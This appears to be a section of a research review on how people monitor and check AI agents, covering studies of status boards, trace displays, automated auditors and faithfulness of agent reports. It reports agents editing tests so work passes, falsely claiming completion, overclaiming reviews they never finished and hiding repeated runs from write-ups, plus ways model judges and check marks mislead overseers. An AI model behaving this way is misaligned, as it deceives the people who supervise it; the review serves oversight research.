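A chatbot answers what people ask, so it should help most when they know their question. The managers' first task fits this account, since they had a precise question and the chatbot saved them from searching for the answer. But all the factory tasks supplied a question, so none measured whether chatbot users would miss an important problem they had no reason to ask about.

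The housing experiment comes closer, because the right house was in a list that people had to decide to open. A recommendation in a chat can make people feel that the search is over. Treating the chatbot as a person may have strengthened that feeling, but the experiment did not test this.

A dashboard can show people something they didn't ask about, but the evidence for this comes mainly from what the students said. There is stronger support for the claim that people have to search a dashboard to find what they need. The managers took 37 seconds longer with it on the first task, and the students described getting lost. The dashboard's overview did not reliably lead to better decisions on the managers' hardest task.

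Figliè and colleagues interpret their results through cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve problems better when the form of the information suits the thinking required. The theory does not explain the first task well. Comparing consumption across days should have suited a chart, yet managers were faster with the chatbot. The effort of learning a new dashboard may have outweighed any benefit from the chart. Earlier research by Liu and colleagues, which both factory papers cite, found that the initial advantages of conversation can shrink with repeated use. People who check an agent dashboard every day would already know its layout, so a chatbot may save them less time than it saved these managers.

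At 10:40, the shop owner can sensibly ask the price agent where the third price came from. The owner is less likely to ask whether the bug agent changed a test, because people mainly ask that when they already suspect it. The change log shows the edit without the owner having to ask. The owner could instead ask, "Is there anything I should know?", but the answer depends on what the agent classes as important.

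Unlike the factory chatbots, which reported on machines, a working agent reports on its own actions. If the bug agent has concluded that the old expected total was out of date, it may describe changing it as a routine correction. Asking again, as some students did, may produce the same account, so the owner needs to see the test itself.

The benefits of a question-and-answer chatbot also don't necessarily apply to an agent's conversation history. The chatbot condensed a large dataset into a short reply, but a history condenses very little, so looking for one edit in it is more like searching an unfamiliar dashboard than asking a question. A status table with three rows, however, takes far less searching than a factory dashboard with many views.

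The factory data did not change while the managers and students worked, so these experiments provide no evidence about whether people would notice that an agent has stopped. They are more useful for designing what happens after the owner notices something. Some students wanted the chatbot and dashboard together, and the website that Dizon and colleagues built shows one way to combine them. An owner could ask the bug agent how it made the test pass and get both a short answer and the edited line in the test file, so the owner would not have to rely on the agent's account of what it changed.

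## Experiments on monitoring AI agents while they run

The data in the factory experiments did not change while people worked. Since 2025, several research groups have tested displays with people whose agents were writing code, making videos or operating websites. The ParallelPilot experiment, which Long and colleagues ran at Microsoft in August 2026, is the fullest comparison of a status display with ordinary agent conversations.

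### A planner, a log and a board for coding agents

ParallelPilot runs alongside a developer's usual coding tools. Its planner takes a list of tickets, which are short written requests for a fix or a feature, and uses a language model to look for links between them, such as one ticket depending on the result of another or two requiring changes to the same file. The planner proposes which agent should do what, and in what order, on a timeline that the developer can rearrange. It then writes opening instructions for each agent and gives each a separate working folder so they don't overwrite one another's work.

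While the agents run, a log records each one's activity at three levels of detail. The raw record holds every event and message. A language model condenses it into notes on context, decisions and progress, and also writes one-line summaries for the board, so the agents don't have to stop and write reports.

The board has a card for each ticket, in columns for finished, running and upcoming work. A card is blue while its agent works, turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs attention, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. Another language model searches the raw record for questions, errors, long silences and completion messages to decide when a card should change. A yellow card shows the agent's question, such as whether an import program should skip a faulty record or stop. To answer, the developer clicks through to the agent's own session.

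Sixteen developers from the company each worked on two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app. Each project had six tickets, and developers had 20 minutes to work on it. They used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, for both projects and also had ParallelPilot for one. Long and colleagues varied the order and which project was paired with ParallelPilot. Without ParallelPilot, developers could still run several agents, keep notes and ask Copilot for a plan. Fifteen of the 16 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running coding agents in parallel.

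| Measure (ratings are from 1 to 7) | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Found it an effort to track every agent | 4.63 | 2.75 |
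| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

The differences in the last four rows were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the first, knowing what each agent was working on, only just missed the threshold.

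### Where the extra output came from

Throughput rose by 63% because developers completed about 36% more tickets in 16% less time. The true gain may be larger, since 14 of the 16 developers ran out of tickets with ParallelPilot, compared with eight without it. But Long and colleagues checked only that each finished ticket matched a real change in the code, so the experiment can't show how many of the extra tickets contained mistakes. The extra agent that developers ran at peak doesn't show that the work was sound either, because careless checking also raises fan-out.

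The board may have contributed little to the throughput. Developers whose ratings of planning and coordination rose most also tended to gain most in tickets per minute (a correlation of 0.62). Gains in the monitoring ratings correlated just as strongly with how efficient people felt, but had no measurable correlation with their output. These correlations are exploratory and come from 16 people, but they fit the design of the task. Two tickets in each project changed the same file and two others had to be done in order, so a planner that spotted these links could prevent rework that a board would only show.

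ParallelPilot also gave the agents better starting conditions by writing their opening instructions. Its users first watched a five-minute video about supervising agents in parallel. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned to the project they did without it, for example by asking Copilot which tickets shared files. So some of the benefit came from knowing what to ask, which doesn't require a special display.

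The ratings for noticing measure the board's effect more directly, because its main purpose was to alert people to finished and stalled agents. They are also more open to bias, because Microsoft researchers built the tool, recruited developers from within the company and asked them to think aloud while filling in the questionnaire. Politeness could explain part of the developers' 6.88 out of 7 rating for the board's usefulness, but probably not the rise of more than two and a half points in the ratings for noticing.

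### Noticing trouble and knowing what to do about it

The developers noticed much more but felt only slightly more in control. Calculating back from the reported p-value gives a plausible range for the true change in felt control, from a drop of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 1.3. So a useful gain is possible, but it is very likely smaller than the gain in noticing.

One reason may be that both conditions used the same coding agent. A yellow card can bring the developer to a stalled agent sooner, but it doesn't make the agent better at following instructions. The developers also had to work out what instruction to give, and a one-line summary is little help with that.

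Some developers thought the status board had taken away work that used to keep them informed. Checking several windows by hand had made them remind themselves what each agent was doing and how far it had got. One described using ParallelPilot as "giving up my internal representation". Another felt inclined to keep going forward and was less likely to ask follow-up questions. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, people who received decisions passively understood the situation less well, though they still knew the basic facts. The developers' accounts suggest that status boards carry the same risk, but Long and colleagues did not test what anyone understood about the code. Fourteen of the 16 developers still preferred ParallelPilot to their usual setup.

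### Finding facts in a recorded run

AgentGUI, a dashboard by Zhao and colleagues, shows running agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Its activity feed separates reasoning from tool calls, and its timeline shows how the agents spent their time. Users can open the files an agent produced.

Eight people reviewed recorded runs of an agent doing two research tasks. In one task the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it refined the instructions for a system that answers medical questions. Each person viewed one task in AgentGUI and the other in the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for that agent. For each run, they answered 14 or 15 questions about what the agent had done, how long each part took, what it had produced and what had gone wrong.

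The eight participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the Hermes Dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the Hermes Dashboard, though the latter average would be about 84% without one person who scored 50%. The speed difference was clearest for questions about timing and output files. All eight answered the timing questions faster with AgentGUI, which suggests that a timeline is better than a list of events for looking up durations.

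This study compared two dashboards that held the same categories of information, so it is evidence about layout but doesn't show whether a dashboard is better than a conversation. AgentGUI made it quicker to find facts when people knew what kind they were looking for, which would help the shop owner catch up at 10:40. The quiz told people where to look, so Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people would notice a problem nobody had asked them about. The runs had also ended before anyone saw them, so the study did not test whether people could correct an agent during a run.

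### Updates during a single task

A person supervising a single agent still has to decide whether to watch it, wait or do something else. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Are You Doing?*, using a voice assistant in a car. A driver might ask it to navigate to someone whose address is in an email and to add a charging stop if the battery runs low. The assistant either worked silently until it had the final answer or announced its planned steps and interim results.

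The 45 participants used the assistant while doing a second task, as drivers must. When the assistant gave updates, they rated it as faster, trusted it more, had a better experience and reported a lower workload, for both simpler and more complex requests. In interviews, they wanted detailed updates at first, fewer once the assistant had proved reliable, and more again when the stakes were high. But a user who has never seen one of the assistant's rare failures would also ask for fewer updates.

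The agent in *Morae* (2025), which operates websites for blind and low-vision people, also gave spoken updates, confirming each step and the final result. Participants rated their awareness of Morae's actions at 6.2 on average, compared with 4.9 for OpenAI's agent Operator and 3.5 for another web agent, TaxyAI. For awareness of results, the scores were 6.4, 4.6 and 2.6. The updates may not account for the whole difference, because the three agents differed in other ways and Operator worked in a remote browser.

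An agent can also pause and ask the user to confirm its work so far. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), confirming at intermediate steps took less total time than checking only at the end, and saved the most time when the agent made an error early. 77% of participants disagreed that the pauses disrupted their work.

For example, suppose the price agent takes ten steps of two minutes each and makes a mistake in step two. If the owner checks only at the end, the agent spends 20 minutes on the first attempt and 18 minutes repeating steps two to ten, for a total of 38 minutes. If the owner catches the mistake at a pause after step five, the total is 28 minutes. A mistake in step eight would happen after the pause, so the total would be 26 minutes with or without it.

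The calculation assumes that the owner answers at once. If the agent starts at 10:00 and is due to pause at 10:10, but the owner is in a meeting until 10:40, the early mistake delays the finish until 10:58 whether or not the agent pauses. If the agent has made no mistake, the pause delays the finish from 10:20 to 10:50. Confirmation steps therefore suit owners who stay nearby. Owners who are away would do better with an agent that keeps working on anything it can later undo.

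### A list of the agent's decisions

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied people who stay nearby while an agent works. Many requests take a minute or two, which is too long to watch comfortably but too short to do other work. Their tool, Sidecar, is a panel beside the agent's usual page. A language model reads the run as it happens and lists decisions that the user's request left open, along with ideas the user might want to explore. One list included the formula an agent had chosen to calculate how many dishes a party needs. The panel also has its own chat, which can answer questions about the run but can't change the work.

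Sixteen people from a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one with the ordinary page. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. The typical wait was just over a minute in both conditions.

| During waits | Ordinary page | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
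| Felt their attention was fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people said that Sidecar helped them find unwanted decisions before the agent finished. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised that they wanted something else and stepped in. With the ordinary page, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when the finished screen appeared. The ordinary page already contained the agent's reasoning and code, at least for the web tools, so the list made decisions easier to find but didn't reveal anything that had been hidden.

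This is some of the better evidence for a filtered log of an agent's work. Unlike the naval change logs, Sidecar lists decisions the user never specified. These are harder for software to identify than an aircraft's movements, but they are closer to what a supervisor needs. For the shop owner, such a list might include "assumed the old expected total was wrong".

Pu and colleagues did not measure how many important decisions the list missed, or whether the finished work was better. Time on the agent's tab is an imperfect measure of attention, since one participant stayed on the tab while using a phone. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement. Participants also differed in which decisions they found relevant. One designer was shown a choice of algorithm, but had deliberately left such matters to the agent and would rather have known where the spacing and fonts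 came from.

ParallelPilot reduced the effort of tracking agents by taking over bookkeeping, but Sidecar increased mental demand because it gave people more to think about. Some of that thinking was useful, but participants also had to relate each suggestion to the agent's work, and new suggestions arrived while they were still considering the last one. Many paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main conversation. With three agents, reading three such panels could easily take up all the time the owner had hoped to save.

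### Going back and changing a message

The strongest argument for keeping the full message record is that people can use it to redirect an agent. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that shows the messages a team of agents exchange and lets the user pause the team, rewrite an earlier message and rerun the work from that point. Before each message, the tool saves the state of every agent, including the page a browsing agent has open. A map of coloured blocks shows each new attempt branching from the previous one.

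The experiments used a team of five agents. One planned and gave orders, and the others browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. The team had failed two questions from GAIA, a set of test tasks for AI assistants. One question asked how many times the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had batted that season. The team took 71 messages to reach a wrong answer.

First, six people each diagnosed both failures, one with AGDebugger and the other with a reduced version that lacked editing and the map. They described the errors equally well with both versions. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. The log for the baseball question contained 6,368 words, which would take about 27 minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed, so they probably skimmed it. Editing added no measurable benefit over a readable record for diagnosis, although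 five of the six preferred to have it.

Eight other people then received a summary of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the failed runs to the right answer. They made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. For example, one person changed a request to identify the player with the most walks into an instruction to sort the batting table by walks and read off the first row. The other edits simplified an instruction or changed the plan.

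Only two of the eight participants reached the right answer, though the group rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5. Those two had both changed messages near the beginning of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less effect because the agents still have all the earlier messages in their context. A language model can also respond differently to the same input, so people often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. Some gave the browsing agent several steps at once, which it could not handle.

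Everyone in this second group could edit messages, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done by writing a new instruction at the end of the conversation. AI agents have also improved greatly since then, and today's might need less precise wording. The study still shows that seeing an error, and even knowing its cause, may not be enough to correct it. ParallelPilot's results also suggest this.

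Editing earlier messages requires a record of those messages, which a status table or a list of file changes does not provide. With that record, the owner could return to the point before the bug agent altered the test, add that the expected total was correct, and let the agent try again. The record doesn't have to be the first thing the owner sees, as long as it is available when needed. Restoring an agent's earlier state also can't reverse some of its actions, such as sending an email.

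### Software that audits the agents

A second AI system can also reduce the reading by doing some of the supervision. AgentGUI includes an automated manager, a language model that breaks a task into criteria it can check, looks for evidence in the trace and the files, and judges each criterion. If something is missing, it tells the agent what to fix and restarts it. Otherwise, it marks the job as solved. Users can request an audit or have the manager check idle agents at regular intervals.

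Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on a job in which an agent had to produce 15 documents from 98 files in an invented patient's medical record. The agents ran on four small models from the Qwen3.5 family, and the manager ran on a larger one. Each small model did the job 50 times.

| Agent's model size (billions of parameters) | Completion before audit | After one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 26% |
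| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 98% |

The manager used at most 1% of the tokens for each model, so the check added little computation. Much of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain probably came from fixing one mechanical fault. The model tended to save documents to locations that its protected workspace rejected, and the audit flagged the missing documents.

Scoring depended on whether the documents existed, not on whether their contents were right. The agents that received an audit also got a second attempt, and no comparison group got a second attempt without the manager's feedback, so simply telling an agent to continue might have produced part of the improvement. The experiment also called the manager only when the scoring program had marked the job incomplete. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether a job is incomplete, and the manager may accept unfinished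 work or send an agent back to redo something that was fine. An audit of this kind would reveal that the price agent had covered only four of six suppliers, but it might miss that one of the prices was a year old.

Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, proposed a display for a whole team of agents that applies similar checks to the user's goals. For a trip, it might show a flight, a hotel and an itinerary, each with conditions that software can test. It hides the individual actions until there is a problem, such as an evening show that clashes with the outbound flight, and then shows which agents' plans conflict and suggests repairs. Its score for each goal is:

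S = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

Hard conditions are requirements, soft conditions are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. If λ is 0.5, a plan that meets three of four requirements and one of two preferences scores 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. A plan that meets every requirement but no preferences also scores 1. The score could hide a missed requirement, so it matters that OrchVis also reports separately whether each goal has been achieved.

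Measuring progress against goals is closer to what supervisors need than counting actions, but Zhou reported no user study. The design also depends on goal conditions that the agents can't change. If the bug agent's goal were "all tests pass", the agent could meet it by editing the test.

### Agents' reports on their own progress

The accuracy of much simpler status displays also depends on where the status comes from. Many agent programs let the model signal whether work remains. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested how accurate such signals are in simulated customer-service jobs. They told the model to end each message to the customer with one of four labels: needs information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They then compared the labels with the actual state of the customer's account and equipment.

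Of the 11 models that did the full set of telecom jobs, four usually left out the stage label. For the other seven, accuracy depended on the stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90% of the time before they had changed anything and about 88% of the time after finishing, but in only 6% to 12% of messages in between. For the five models that did worst in the middle, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage the job had already left, and most of the other wrong labels marked the job as complete too early. In one run, the model declared the job done when the customer's connection measured 27.5 megabits per second, although the job required at least 200.

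Newer models made a different mistake, reporting finished jobs as still at an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra identified the stage correctly every time in the middle of a job, once the researchers had removed some formatting that their software couldn't read, but it recognised completion only 48% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had the same weakness. On a status board, this error is less dangerous than a premature "done", because the owner would wait for finished work instead of accepting unfinished work. It would still waste time, and the owner wouldn't know that the agent was free.

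Some of the errors may be due more to how the labels were defined than to what the models knew. A model about to take the second of three actions could reasonably call itself "ready to act", although the rules reserved that label for jobs in which nothing had changed yet. In a second test with scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues found that models mostly failed by omitting the report or going straight to the next action, not by choosing a wrong label. A board that relied on those reports would keep showing the last one it received.

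Software can detect some states without querying the model, such as when an agent has requested permission, when its program has stopped or when 12 minutes have passed since its last action. ParallelPilot's board uses records like these. A record of the agent's activity cannot by itself show that the customer's connection is fast enough or that the discount is right, so somebody has to measure the speed or place a test order.

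## Experiments on checking what an agent has done

An agent can complete every step of a task and still return a wrong answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people catch such answers. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool whose agent looks up information and carries out tasks on the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

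Magentic-UI presents the agent's work essentially as a conversation history, with the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and a series of screenshots.

### Small errors in a long trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, collect tuna appetizer recipes in a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or try again. Among completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong.

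These figures measure the combined performance of the person and the agent, so they overstate how often people overlooked an error. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits a year. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the five-year-old's costs $30, the two-year-old gets in free, and annual passes for the family cost $300. (These prices are invented.) The saving is:

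4 × (2 × 40 + 30) − 300 = $140

The answer changes with assumptions that the question left open, or with a guess:

| What the agent assumes | One visit | Four visits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prices | $110 | $440 | $140 |
| Youth ticket guessed at $25 | $105 | $420 | $120 |
| State residents pay $5 less per ticket | $95 | $380 | $80 |
| Weekend tickets cost $8 more | $134 | $536 | $236 |

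A guess that is $5 too low changes the cost of a visit by 5% but the saving by 14%. The steps are the same in every row: find the prices, add them up, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes. So someone who checks only whether the steps make sense will approve all four answers.

Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about this, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The assumption seems to have depended on the website's layout. The agent consistently assumed that the user was not a resident on the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box, and that the user was a resident on the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page.

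Many participants looked first at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed off. A plausible dollar figure gives them no reason to open it. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway.

Some tasks had no single right answer to check against. Three participants saw that ticket prices varied by day. One wanted the average price, another the highest price and the third only weekend prices. One of the three also received only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough. A display can reveal such choices, but only the user can decide which one is right.

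### Three ways to condense a trace

For the second study, the researchers built three shorter displays by hand, each linked to annotated screenshots. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a written justification of the answer with clickable citations. The third listed the task's requirements, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions that affected the answer. For the aquarium task, an assumption might be "the family does not live in Washington State".

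Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one, and the full trace was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

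The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give no confidence intervals for this study. Treating every judgement as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −2 to 54 percentage points for the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the list. Each design also had its own set of tasks, so the list's tasks may have contained easier errors. Eight participants had already taken part in the first study.

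Participants' written comments are more informative than the percentages. Several accepted a wrong answer because, as one put it, "the overall process looks quite reasonable". This is a weak test because an agent can follow a sound method and still misread one price. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 200 answers, 95 right ones and 80 wrong ones would look reasonable. Someone who accepted all of these would be wrong 46% of the time, barely better than the 50% from accepting every answer.

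The flowchart encouraged this test because it showed the plan's outline but left out the details that contained most of the errors. Screenshots and citations could also mislead participants. Some took the presence of evidence as proof, or looked at only one of several screenshots supporting a claim.

But people also needed to see the agent's process. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read a review to check whether its writer had a child. Others wanted to know whether a fact came from an official page or from an AI-generated search summary. The list of requirements gave little of this context, and one participant called it "very torn apart". People opened the original trace eight times when using the list, four times when using the flowchart and twice when using the cited text.

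Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. One also liked that this design showed what the agent had failed to find, because the other two had made the result look more certain than it was. Eight participants ranked the designs by how well they would support checking, and the full trace came first on average, although the whole group liked it least overall. The naval replays were also popular but helped little.

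### More confidence, but no more errors caught

The third study had 12 new participants and compared a combined design with a version of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. The combined design kept the full trace and added highlights, requirements and assumptions. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

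Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The effect sizes below are differences in units of standard deviation:

| Measure | Trace | Combined design | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
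| Confidence overall (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when they caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The rise in accuracy amounts to two judgements, from 35 to 37 correct out of 48. The paper's figures imply that participants improved only at judging right answers. They rejected two right answers with the trace and none with the combined design, but caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

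The confidence ratings are more worrying, because with the combined design, people were slightly more confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones. With the trace, people were 1.4 points more confident in the right answers they accepted than in the wrong ones, so their doubts were a useful guide to what to recheck.

Only one of the seven intervals excludes zero, and it barely does. It is based on 11 missed errors per display and was calculated as if several judgements by the same person were independent, so it is probably too narrow. The study therefore gives some evidence of false confidence but doesn't establish how large the effect is. The participants were also unusual in that they worked for a technology company and had been asked to look for errors. They could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which few people would do at home. This may have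 reduced the difference between the results for the two displays.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence, though they did not test a version without them. The marks looked like an independent inspection, but the researchers had based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a check mark.

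Even accurate check marks can mislead, because they cover only the items on the list. The aquarium calculation could have check marks for two adults, one five-year-old and four visits and still use a guessed ticket price. One participant complained that a check mark conveyed total certainty and couldn't show a degree of confidence. Another found the plan, requirements and assumptions sensible and concluded that the results were correct.

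### Involving people in the plan

A person could instead step in before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people, who used an agent for six simulated errands, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran, some could approve or correct each action as it ran, and others could do both or neither. Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed.

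Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. Letting people edit did not reliably make their trust better match the plan's quality. Editing improved one flawed plan but made all three good ones slightly worse on average.

Some of that trust was more reasonable than it sounds, because one of the "flawed" plans, for the credit card payment, led to a correct result 78% of the time when the agent ran it without help. The clearest failure came from a request to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. A human assistant could have followed the same plan easily, so to see the fault, participants had to remember that limit from the tutorial.

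Seeing the result helped more than seeing the plan. Among people who only watched, 89% trusted the currency plan, and 52% still trusted the outcome after the agent ran it. Letting people correct the agent's actions during the run also helped on one task, a trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. The success rate was 6% for people who only watched and 23% for those who could make corrections.

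Participants who edited plans or supervised actions found the work more demanding and were less confident in the stage they worked on. Their trust was also no better matched to whether the agent was right. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2022 to 2023, and about a third of the runs that began with a top-rated plan still ended wrong. That failure rate is out of date because today's agents carry out plans far more reliably, but the difficulty of spotting a faulty plan that looks plausible depends less on the model.

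### When the log and the cart disagree

All of these designs rely on text about what the agent did, and that text may be wrong. In the one failed pizza order, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

A display for such an order could draw on four sources:

| Source | What it might contain | How it can mislead |
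|---|---|---|
| Recorded event | Three clicks on "Add to order" | A click may have no effect |
| Summary by another model | "Added a pizza, garlic puffs and fries" | The model may misread the record or repeat the agent's claims |
| Agent's own report | "Your order is ready" | The agent may overstate or leave things out |
| The thing itself | A cart with two items | Somebody has to look at it |

A recorded event is strong evidence that the agent took an action and weaker evidence that the action worked.

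### How accurate agents' reports are

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported. The share with a false claim is lower, because an unsupported claim may be true.

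In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent changed a program to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit but was wrong about its effect. The set includes only errors that users noticed, so it probably underrepresents those that are hard to discover.

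Agents also misreport how much they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on long but feasible reviews, such as a security audit of a program's files, and asked them to report how they had scoped the work. Software counted a file as read if the agent had seen one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents read every file in only 32% of 1,140 runs.

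Agents claimed a complete review in 53% of the 774 incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 28% and admitted it in 20%. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. A language model classified the reports, but the file counts came from recorded tool calls. A status display could show the same count, for example "23 of 40 files opened", without asking the agent.

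An agent's report can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two agents tried to invent a better way to train AI models. Neither came close to a recent human invention. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. One write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and the other left them out. The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they were unhelpful, already known or both. The test covered only one task and two agents, but it shows why checking each sentence against the record is not enough.

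Automatic checking can still catch many ordinary errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. But the detector checks claims only against the record, so it can miss an outdated price that the agent copied and reported accurately.

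### Summaries by a second model

A model that summarises an agent's run reads the agent's own messages, which may mislead it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines language models that judge whether an agent has succeeded, a task close to writing a status summary. In simulated customer service, the judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of completion, whether or not the actions had worked. In another set of tasks, agents sometimes looked up information, changed nothing and then reported success. Long and complex sequences of actions swayed the judges in those tasks.

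This evidence is indirect, because a judge gives a verdict while a summary may only list events. The safest summaries would quote or link to the recorded event behind each line. The second and third Magentic-UI studies don't show how well this would work in practice, because people wrote the annotations in the displays, and a model would add its own mistakes.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

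Many agents also display reasoning, such as the bug agent's remark that the expected total was out of date. Researchers call such text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A common test is to plant a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the stated reasoning is incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models often omit hints that changed their answers. It also cites newer work describing "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing out its deliberations long after it has settled on an answer.

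Another test asks two questions that cannot both be answered yes, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. A model that answers yes to both and gives a different argument each time probably did not reach its answers through those arguments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three such models showed the same tendency, though that comparison used only one kind of hint.

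Stated reasoning is still useful. Research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* suggests that it tends to be faithful when a model needs to write out its steps to solve the problem. In the Epoch AI test, agents were more candid in their reasoning than in their write-ups. For example, one agent's reasoning described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Most of these faithfulness tests use single questions, so they don't show how often the reasons in a long agent run are unreliable.

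How much this matters depends on what the supervisor is trying to do. To judge the discount repair, the shop owner needs to know whether the old total was out of date, which a receipt can settle. The owner doesn't need to know whether the agent changed the test for that reason. But predicting whether the agent will change other tests does require knowing why it changed this one, and the stated reason is weaker evidence for that.

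### Wording a status label

An agent's circumstances can also affect whether it reports that a task is done. In one of their scripted tests, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was no closer to completion, but false reports of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models. A shop owner who hands the final tests to a second agent could see the same kind of false report on the first agent's card.

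A label could instead state where it comes from and what it covers:

| Label | Source | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Agent reports that it has finished" | Agent's message | Whether the work is complete or correct |
| "6 of 6 suppliers have a price" | Count in the spreadsheet | Whether the prices are current |
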